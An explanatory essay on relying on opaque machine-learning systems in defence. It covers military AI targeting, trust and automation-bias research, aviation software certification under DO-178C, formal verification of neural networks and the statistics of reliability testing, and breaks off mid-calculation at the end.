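# Relying on Systems That Cannot Be Inspected: Safety Engineering, Trust in Automation and Machine Learning in Defence

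## What it means to trust a system that cannot be inspected

A system is opaque, or a black box, when the people relying on it can see its outputs but cannot follow how it produced them. Machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of written instructions, has produced many such systems, and armed forces now use some of them to pick out targets. An officer at a targeting screen may have seconds to accept or reject the software's classification of a shape in an image as a missile launcher. The screen shows the classification, perhaps with a score, but no reasons for it. The officer cannot inspect the software to see how it reached that result, and has no time to find someone who can.

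The Maven Smart System, the US military's AI platform for targeting, takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it), and about 5,000 afterwards. That is about one target every 17 seconds over 24 hours, though it is the capacity of a whole system that many people share. US Central Command says AI has cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. This too is the length of a process, not the time one person gets for one decision.

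Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came round, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. The account is second-hand, covers only one man, and leaves out how often the flagged targets were real. His clicking was reasonable if nearly all of them were real and dangerous if many were not, but an observer could not have told which was the case just by watching him.

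### Where opacity comes from

A system can be opaque because somebody keeps its design secret, because the user lacks the training to understand it, or because it is so complex that even its builders cannot follow it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew much the same division in 2016, and it is useful mainly because the remedies differ. A security clearance or a contract can lift secrecy, and a course or access to an expert can make up for missing training, but none of these helps when the system is too complex for its own builders.

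Inspecting a system means checking its design and internal workings. The operator of conventional radar software that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile usually cannot do this, because the code is classified and the operator is not a programmer. But a team of engineers can read the software's rules and identify which of them produced a label, and the operator can rely on the engineers' confidence in it. Large conventional programs can become too large for one engineer to understand as a whole, but engineers can still examine them in parts, each of which people wrote for a purpose.

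Machine learning adds opacity that comes from complexity, usually on top of the other two kinds. Claude, the language model that the US military has used inside Maven, is a commercial product whose maker, Anthropic, does not publish its weights. Publishing them would end the secrecy, but the targeter would still not know why a target had appeared on the screen, and in most cases neither would Anthropic's engineers.

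### How engineers train a neural network

The systems at issue here are mostly neural networks, and a neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. An image enters it as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The basic piece of the formula, called a unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum, commonly with zero in place of any negative value:

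output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is one more adjustable number. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the outputs of the one before. The last layer produces a score for every possible answer, such as "tank", "truck" or "nothing". Large networks have billions of weights.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are noise. Engineers then feed in examples that people have already labelled. For each batch of examples, a training program expresses the gap between the network's answers and the labels as a single number, the loss L. It then works out by calculus how L would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

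new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The symbol η stands for a small step size. If a weight is 0.40, the slope ∂L/∂w is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.38. The program updates all the weights at once in this way and repeats the process many thousands of times. Engineers choose the examples, the layout of the layers and the measure of loss, but nobody chooses the values of the resulting weights.

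Anyone who has the file can read that 0.38, so it is slightly misleading to say that nobody can look inside a neural network. But a reader can't learn anything about tanks from the number alone. Training produced that value because a small shift lowered the error given the values of all the other weights at that moment, and the weight's effect on any new picture still depends on the others. Each weight affects many different answers, and whatever in the network corresponds to "has a turret" is usually spread over many weights. With a written rule such as "if the aircraft is faster than 300 knots and sends no identification signal, mark it unknown", a reviewer can ask the author why the threshold is 300 and argue about it.

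If most of the tank pictures in the training set show muddy ground, a network can lower its loss by responding to mud, and an engineer would not discover this by reading the weights. Researchers have had some success in working out what particular parts of a network respond to, but they are still far from being able to check each identification. A language model can also print a justification beside its answer, but this is another output of the same arithmetic and may not match how the model produced the answer.

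### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

When people cannot inspect a system, they must decide whether to use it on some other basis, which researchers usually call trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of switching the system on, leaving it in control or following its advice.

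Other writers have used "trust" for the intention to rely, or for the act of relying. Lee and See keep trust, as an attitude, separate from both because other factors also affect whether an operator relies on a system. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also matter. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. An officer ordered to use targeting software would be an example. So a questionnaire in which operators say they trust a system does not establish that they use it well, nor can their trust be inferred from the fact that they use it.

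Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Suppose identification software is right 95% of the time over open desert and 60% of the time in towns, and an officer believes it is right about 80% of the time everywhere. The officer distrusts it in the desert and overtrusts it in towns, even though 80% may be about right on average. The officer's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, because it does not vary with these differences in the software's accuracy.

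### Four outcomes, two errors

Whatever the officer feels, each piece of advice has four possible outcomes, because it can be right or wrong and the officer can follow or reject it. The two errors are following wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance, and rejecting right advice, which they call under-reliance.

A civilian experiment shows how the counting works. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars whether the asking prices in real listings were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from a language model, and the researchers chose listings for which the advice was right in exactly three-quarters of cases. The first row below gives the results, as percentages of all decisions, for the 60 people who saw only the model's verdict with no explanation. The other rows are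 calculated for hypothetical people who follow a fixed habit.

| | Right advice, followed | Right advice, rejected | Wrong advice, followed | Wrong advice, rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| Always follows | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Always rejects | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Tells right from wrong every time | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 |

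The participants did worse than they would have done by accepting all of the model's advice. They followed the advice in 68% of the cases where it was right and 56% of the cases where it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell the difference. Across the whole experiment they overruled the model in 30.5% of decisions, and more than two thirds of those overrulings replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The participants were volunteers on a fixed fee with nothing at stake, so these percentages may not hold in a command post.

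In the always-follows row, a user who accepts every piece of advice outscores the real participants without exercising any judgement. A high score can therefore come from good advice and a compliant user. This is a problem for any rule that a human must approve each strike, since a person who clicks "accept" every time satisfies the rule. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

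### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley named these errors, and most later work has kept their terms. They called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They used a third term, "abuse", for managers and designers automating a task without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with the result. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

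"Misuse" here implies no bad intent. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, tie the two words to gains and losses: misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would have served better, and disuse is the reverse. A little algebra makes this precise. Let p be the probability that the advice is right, F the harm from following wrong advice and R the harm from rejecting right advice. Following costs (1 − p) × F on average and rejecting costs p × R, so an officer with nothing else to go on should follow the advice when

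p > F / (F + R)

If striking a false target is as bad as passing over a real one, the software only has to be right more than half the time. If it is nine times as bad, the software has to be right more than nine times in ten. The same software can therefore be worth relying on for one purpose and not for another.

The formula also shows that the terms are used loosely. If an officer follows advice that is right 99% of the time, and this time it is wrong, the officer has not misused the software in this sense, provided the stakes justify a 99% standard. Yet many experiments would count that case as over-reliance, because they score each decision by its outcome. Outcomes are easier to collect, but they do not show whether the person had any way of knowing that the advice was wrong.

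Two further tendencies lead people into these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice, or to miss a problem because the automation raised no alert. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted by Dzindolet and colleagues. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of human judgement even when the algorithm does better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and then to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

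People can rely too much or too little on an automated aid in much the same setting. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. When the students saw a computer aid's answer before giving their own, their error rate was 0.27 on pictures the aid got wrong and 0.13 on pictures it got right. This tendency to over-rely on the aid appeared whether it was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. In companion studies, students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own, and at the end they chose whether a small reward should depend on their answers or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own. The first result concerns answers to pictures and the second a choice about whose answers to bet on, and the researchers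 call the evidence indirect. Still, it seems important whether people see the aid's answer before or after making their own judgement.

That is a problem for researchers as well as designers. If an officer has already decided that the shape is a launcher and the software agrees, researchers cannot tell from the click on "accept" whether the officer relied on the software. So they commonly have people answer before seeing the advice, then let them revise. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way. This method isolates the effect of the advice well, but it differs from the situation of Manson's targeter, who looked at targets that the software had already picked out. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, not specialists in the task.

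### Whether a system deserves reliance, and whether people rely on it

Whether a system deserves reliance and whether people rely on it are separate questions. The first depends on how often the system is right in its intended use, under what conditions, and how serious the consequences of its errors are. Engineers answer it with assurance, the documented evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people, formal standards set out what that evidence must contain. The second question depends on people and on the time, orders and displays they work with, and researchers answer it with experiments and field studies. With calibrated trust, people would rely on a system as much as it deserves, but nothing guarantees that trust will be calibrated.

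Adoption in particular is poor evidence of merit. Manson told Hendrix that every US combatant command, a headquarters that directs American forces in a region or a function, now uses the Maven Smart System. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that AI targeting had reduced harm in early American experiments in Somalia, where civilian harm rose with its introduction. The rise could have other causes, and early trials in Somalia do not settle how good the present system is, but the number of commands that use it does not settle that either.

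## How safety-critical software is approved, and where machine learning does not fit

Passengers and most pilots never read the software that helps fly their aircraft. They rely on a file of evidence that engineers compile while writing the software and that a regulator checks before the aircraft enters service. In civil aviation, the main standard for this evidence is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) calls it the primary document that American, European and Canadian regulators use for aircraft software. Armed forces have their own safety standards, though many also use DO-178C for their aircraft. DO-178C does not cover a targeting system such as Maven, but it details what inspecting software involves, and so what engineers lose when they cannot inspect it.

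### Hazard severity sets the assurance level

Safety engineers assess the aircraft before its software. They list the aircraft's functions, ask how each could fail, and grade the effects from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The worst effect a piece of software could cause normally determines its design assurance level, from E up to A.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) works through these grades for ADIMA, an experimental system in which a neural network identifies the lights plugged into an aircraft's electronics from their electrical behaviour. Its possible failures span the whole scale. The last column gives the structural coverage required at each level, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise.

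| Level | Severity | Example from ADIMA | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | It treats some other device as a light, which could start a fire | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | The emergency lighting fails completely | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | It reports a dead light as healthy | Statement |
| D | Minor | It reports a healthy light as broken, and mechanics replace it early | None |
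| E | No safety effect | It assigns the wrong colour to a light | None |

The level depends as much on how the software is used as on the software itself. Luettig and colleagues, for example, assign the same technique Level D for cabin lighting and Level A for emergency lighting.

DO-178C requires Level D software to meet 26 objectives and Level A software to meet 71, and for 30 of those 71 somebody other than the author must do the checking. None of the objectives is a failure rate, so "Level A" describes how thoroughly people built and checked a program, not how often it fails. For physical parts, engineers can estimate from wear and past breakdowns whether a catastrophic failure is rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, the usual target for large aircraft. Software fails because it contains mistakes, not because it wears out, and nobody has a dependable way of counting undiscovered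 mistakes. DO-178C therefore requires more careful construction and checking when a failure would be more serious, on the assumption that this leaves fewer mistakes.

### Tracing each requirement to code and tests

To stop a pilot from reversing the engines' thrust in mid-air, engineers might write this requirement: "Unlock reverse thrust only if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the aircraft's weight is on its wheels or the wheels are turning." They break it down into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information, and then write the code and the tests.

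At each stage, developers record links in both directions, a practice called traceability. A reviewer can follow the links down from each requirement to confirm that code implements it and a test covers it, or up from any line of code to find out why it exists. A line with no requirement behind it may be a leftover, or it may do something that nobody asked for.

### What coverage shows

Testers write tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code those tests run. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that if some code never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something unintended.

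The thrust requirement has the form "if A and (B or C), unlock", where A is the lever, B is weight on the wheels and C is wheels turning. Statement coverage, which Level C requires, means that every statement runs at least once. Here, one test with A and B true is enough. Decision coverage, which Level B adds, means that the whole condition is true at least once and false at least once. Two tests achieve that, one with A and B true and C false, and the other with only B true. But code that left out C would pass both tests.

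Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each of A, B and C can change the outcome by itself while the other two stay fixed. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels turning | Unlock? | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes | Basis for comparison |
| 2 | false | true | false | no | Differs from test 1 only in A |
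| 3 | true | false | false | no | Differs from test 1 only in B |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes | Differs from test 3 only in C |

The program that ignores C now fails test 4. For a decision with n independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Ten conditions therefore need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

These four tests can miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer wrote "B or C, but not both". All four tests pass and coverage is complete, yet the reversers stay locked whenever the aircraft has its weight on its wheels and the wheels are turning, as happens on every ordinary landing. Anyone writing tests from the requirement would almost certainly include an ordinary landing and catch the mistake. Developers therefore write tests from the requirements and use coverage only to check whether the tests left something out.

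### Where a neural network breaks each step

An engineer can write the requirement "recognise a runway sign at up to 75 metres", but nobody can write down what a sign looks like as a pattern of pixel values, so the training examples have to supply that. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a test case around this problem, an experimental Runway Sign Classifier that finds airport signs in images from an aircraft's forward camera. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* describes the first version, in which they counted the training images as part of the requirements and had colleagues review them. They used 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 frames from YouTube videos of real taxiing.

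Reviewers can check 500 images for wrong labels, but they cannot tell from the images what the network will learn, as in the example of the tanks on muddy ground. Unlike a written requirement, which includes only what its author intended, a photograph includes everything that was in front of the camera.

Traceability fails next. Dmitriev and colleagues assume that it is practically impossible to link the value of a weight to a particular function of the network. They therefore treat the finished network as the low-level requirements, since its arithmetic is precise enough to program from. The code then traces perfectly to the network, but the gap now lies between the network and the written requirements above it, because no one can say which of the network's numbers serve which requirement, or whether some serve none.

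A neural network can reach full code coverage without being meaningfully tested. Its code is mostly a loop that runs the same few lines of arithmetic for every unit, so any picture will execute them. The only decision in the loop is whether a sum is negative. Any picture will produce some sums that are negative and some that are not, which covers both outcomes, and because the decision has a single condition, this also satisfies MC/DC. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of a network's code. The network distinguishes a sign from a parked van through its weights, which the coverage tool treats as data. Researchers have proposed counting how many units a set of tests activates instead, but it is unclear how such a count would correspond to an assurance level.

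These failures matter less at the lower end of the scale. Dmitriev's group puts the sign reader at Level D if it only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, and they found that they could meet all the DO-178C objectives that apply at that level. This is a modest result, because Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage and so requires little examination of the inside of any software, with or without a network.

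If the system also brakes the aircraft when the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign, it moves up to Level C and the difficult objectives apply. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues met 14 of 23 additional objectives directly and covered four more by testing the network on an ordinary computer. They justified the other five, including traceability and statement coverage, by changing the design. Two different networks, trained by different people on pictures from different flight simulators, process the same scene, and a simple monitor blocks the output when their results differ.

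The argument for this design depends on the two networks seldom making the same mistake, and experience with ordinary software is discouraging. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a missile-interception program on a million test inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two simulators could easily leave out the same thing, such as dirt on the camera lens. The monitor is also lenient. It requires the two networks' boxes around a sign to share at least 32% of the total area they cover, so two boxes of equal size pass when a little under half of each overlaps the other. The researchers chose that figure to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not derive it from how far apart the boxes could safely be. Both studies are the researchers' own assessments, and no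 regulator has ruled on them.

### Parnas and the missile shield

The sign reader can be tested at real airports, but no such test was possible for the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on flight software for the US Navy, resigned from a panel advising the initiative. He then argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that even if the shield's software happened to work, nobody could ever have good grounds for relying on it.

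He began by comparing ordinary software with a bridge. An engineer can load a bridge with a few different weights and infer how it will behave under weights in between, since a slightly heavier load strains it only slightly more. But a small change in input can send a program down a completely different path, and there are far too many paths to test. He argued that, in practice, large programs become reliable because people use them, find the faults and repair them.

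The designers of a missile defence system could not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a rehearsal, so the software's first realistic test would be its first use in battle. That battle would be over long before a programmer could fix anything.

Some supporters hoped that artificial intelligence would help. Parnas did not object to programs that do things once thought to need human intelligence, but he saw no general method in them that could be applied to missile defence. He did object to heuristic programs, which at the time meant programs built from rules of thumb that experts seemed to follow. Their programmers add another rule whenever the existing rules get a case wrong, and end up with a program whose behaviour they understand poorly and cannot predict.

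Neural networks learn differently, but the objection seems to carry over, since training also consists of correcting errors on examples until the errors become rare. Developers today can answer it better than those of 1985 could, because they can measure a network's accuracy on thousands of examples not used in training. But that accuracy is informative only if the examples resemble what the system will meet in use. Developers of a shield against an unknown attack cannot be sure that they do, so Parnas's first complaint still applies.

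The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, replied at the end of 1985. It accepted that software for a tightly centralised shield would be too complex to test, and it criticised designers for choosing the weapons and sensors before considering the software. It proposed loosely connected battle stations that could fight with little communication, so that engineers could test a few and infer how the rest would perform. Other supporters of the shield pointed to the American telephone network, a huge distributed system that seldom failed as a whole, and argued that a shield did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

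The proposal had merit as engineering, since smaller and more separate parts are easier to test. But the behaviour of a few stations is a reliable guide to the behaviour of many only if their failures are independent, and stations running the same software would tend to fail in the same way. The telephone network had matured through decades of daily use, mostly without anyone trying to destroy it. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was a significant probability of catastrophic software failure the first time such a system was used in a real war. The government ended the programme in 1993 without building the full shield, so the dispute was never settled in practice.

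### What formal proof adds

Parnas also doubted that mathematical proof would solve the shield's software problems, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the program must do, and nobody could write that statement for an unknown attack. Where engineers can write one, a proof is stronger than any test because it covers every input in a stated range. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs for some of their verification.

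The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best manoeuvre for a vast number of encounters and stored the results in tables of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for the onboard computers. In 2016 researchers trained 45 small networks, totalling about three megabytes, to imitate the tables. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Each has 300 units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged.

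Each of those units is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, when it passes its sum through unchanged. Once the on-off pattern of all the units is fixed, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and a computer can readily work out its highest and lowest scores. The difficulty is that 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Provers get round this by showing that most patterns cannot occur. A toy network shows how. It has one input x, between 0 and 1, and a score y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, where

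h₁ = max(0, 2x − 3), h₂ = max(0, x + 1), h₃ = max(0, x − 0.5)

Suppose y must never exceed 1.6. The sum 2x − 3 is always negative, so h₁ is always off. The sum x + 1 is always positive, so h₂ is always on. Only h₃ can be either on or off, which leaves two cases to check instead of eight. If x is at most 0.5, then h₃ is zero and y = x + 1, which is at most 1.5. If x is larger, then y = (x + 1) − (x − 0.5), which is 1.5. The limit therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of x.

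In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program named Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Reluplex proved many of the properties for the networks they applied to. In other cases it found a counterexample, an encounter in which the advice broke the rule, and some runs reached the time limit without a result. Later provers settle most of the same cases in seconds.

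The size of network that provers can handle depends on the question. Proofs that cover a wide range of inputs, like those for ACAS Xu, still mostly concern networks with hundreds or a few thousand units. Provers can now handle some networks with millions of weights when the question is only whether small changes to one particular picture can change the network's answer. The largest example in the field's annual competition, VGG-16, has about 138 million weights, though the easier versions of the task let only a few pixels vary. Comparable proofs are well out of reach for language models with billions of weights.

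Besides size, there is the problem of defining which inputs a proof should cover. For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead and closing" translates easily into limits on five numbers. The sign reader takes in 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers, and there is no known set of limits on them that means "this picture contains a runway sign". So a proof about one photograph and images that differ only slightly from it does not establish what the network will do at the next airport. ACAS Xu was also unusually easy because the tables already gave the right answers for the networks to reproduce.

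### What regulators propose instead

Civil regulators accept that the old chain of evidence does not fit machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning that traditional design assurance cannot be relied on to show that such systems are safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that requirements passed down from one level to the next may not fully describe what a learned system does.

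EASA's main answer is learning assurance, which is evidence about the data and the training process where evidence about hand-written logic is missing. Engineers often draw the conventional process as a V, with requirements broken down into code on the left and tests built back up on the right. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, inserted a second dip for learning and called the result the W-shaped process. As Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe it, the developers work through these steps:

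1. They set requirements for the system and for its learned component.
2. They collect and label data to match those requirements, and divide the data into sets for training, validation and final testing.
3. They choose candidate network designs and decide how to measure success.
4. They train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and pick one.
5. They evaluate the chosen network on the test set, estimate how well it will do on new data, and pass its failures to the safety engineers.
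6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and check its speed, its memory use and whether the conversion has made it less accurate.
7. They verify independently that the data were complete and correctly used, and finally test the whole system against its requirements.

Much of the tracing now applies to the data. In the Level C study, Dmitriev and colleagues tagged each image with the written conditions it satisfied, so that a chart would show if a condition such as fog was missing. Their list had three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, height and sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations, but the first network's data set had only 500 images. As with MC/DC, the images can include every condition and still miss most combinations. Tagging also cannot show that images are missing for a condition nobody listed.

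EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also issued draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to automation with little or no human supervision.

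The FAA is moving from individual projects towards general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing and could drift from the behaviour that engineers approved. Weitering (2024) noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the plan sets no dates. The agency has also supported a more flexible method, the Overarching Properties, which Luettig and colleagues applied to ADIMA. Under this method, a developer argues that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. The last argument is especially difficult to make for a neural network, because nobody can identify which part of the weights falls outside the specified behaviour.

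The nearest successor to DO-178C for machine learning is a joint draft standard, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their joint committee was formed in 2019. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first issue that covers only neural networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, in uses no higher than Level C. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

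### What regulators have approved

In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA reported that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. The leading candidate was Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to watch for other aircraft. Its makers were seeking approval from the FAA and EASA at the same time, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that they were aiming for Level C. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* quoted EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, as saying that an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. No such certification seems to have been announced since. In July 2026 Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described approval for safety-critical roles as a future step,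 and predicted that narrow applications would be approved first.

The highest level the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard covers is the one intended for PilotEye. For a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, a manufacturer would have to surround the network with conventional parts that can contain its errors, or negotiate a special case with the regulator.

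## How much testing it would take to replace inspection

Engineers who cannot inspect a system could instead run it under realistic conditions, count its failures, and accept it if there were few enough. This would work for a neural network as well as for hand-written code, because testers only need to see the outputs. The difficulty is how long the testing would have to last.

### The test-time formula

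Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. Testers who want confidence C that the true rate is below λ make the test so long that a system with rate λ would get through it with a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours, testers need about 30,000 hours without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Ten units running day and night would complete those hours in about four months. The target for large aircraft is fewer than one failure per billion hours, which would take about 3 billion failure-free hours to show. Running day and night, one unit would need about 342,000 years to complete them, and a thousand units would need about 342 years.

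These are minimum times because they assume no failures. If the system fails once, the required test time rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of λ or worse would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that a system that passes is 95% likely to be good, since that also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

For equipment that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, testers count demands instead of hours. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s let designers assume at best one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. At the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number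 on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Why repairs and spare copies do not help enough

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units on test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

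Testers could repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

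Developers could also run three separately written versions and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, the system will fail about 300 times as often as calculated, and a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already shown that such joint failures are common in less reliable programs.

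Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much. A system that receives one input a day is much easier to test quickly, if someone can determine the right answer to each test. In a 2011 follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

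### What a clean record predicts

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing is likely to go on. They began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, as a way of representing ignorance, and then updated on the clean record. The result is simple:

Chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A failure-free record is a fair guide to how a system will perform over a much shorter period, but a poor guide over a much longer one. After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

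The two authors acknowledged that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they worked out what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to put that chance at 46% before the test, which raised it by four percentage points.

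This argument also counts against software that engineers can inspect. Nobody has shown by testing that software approved under DO-178C fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators set this target and then accepted evidence that could not show the software met it. Some engineers replied that regulators were therefore right to leave failure rates out of software approval.

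Unlike testing, review and proof offer grounds for believing that a simple program contains no relevant mistakes, and so would never fail however long it ran. This is not a reasonable hope for most learned systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the point about driverless cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning and cannot be expected to be free of faults.

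### How earlier evidence shortens the test

A simplified calculation shows how much prior evidence can save. Suppose engineers have grounds to give a probability p that the system is so good it will practically never fail during the test. Otherwise, they assume, its failure rate is λ. To become C sure that it is the good kind, they need a failure-free test of

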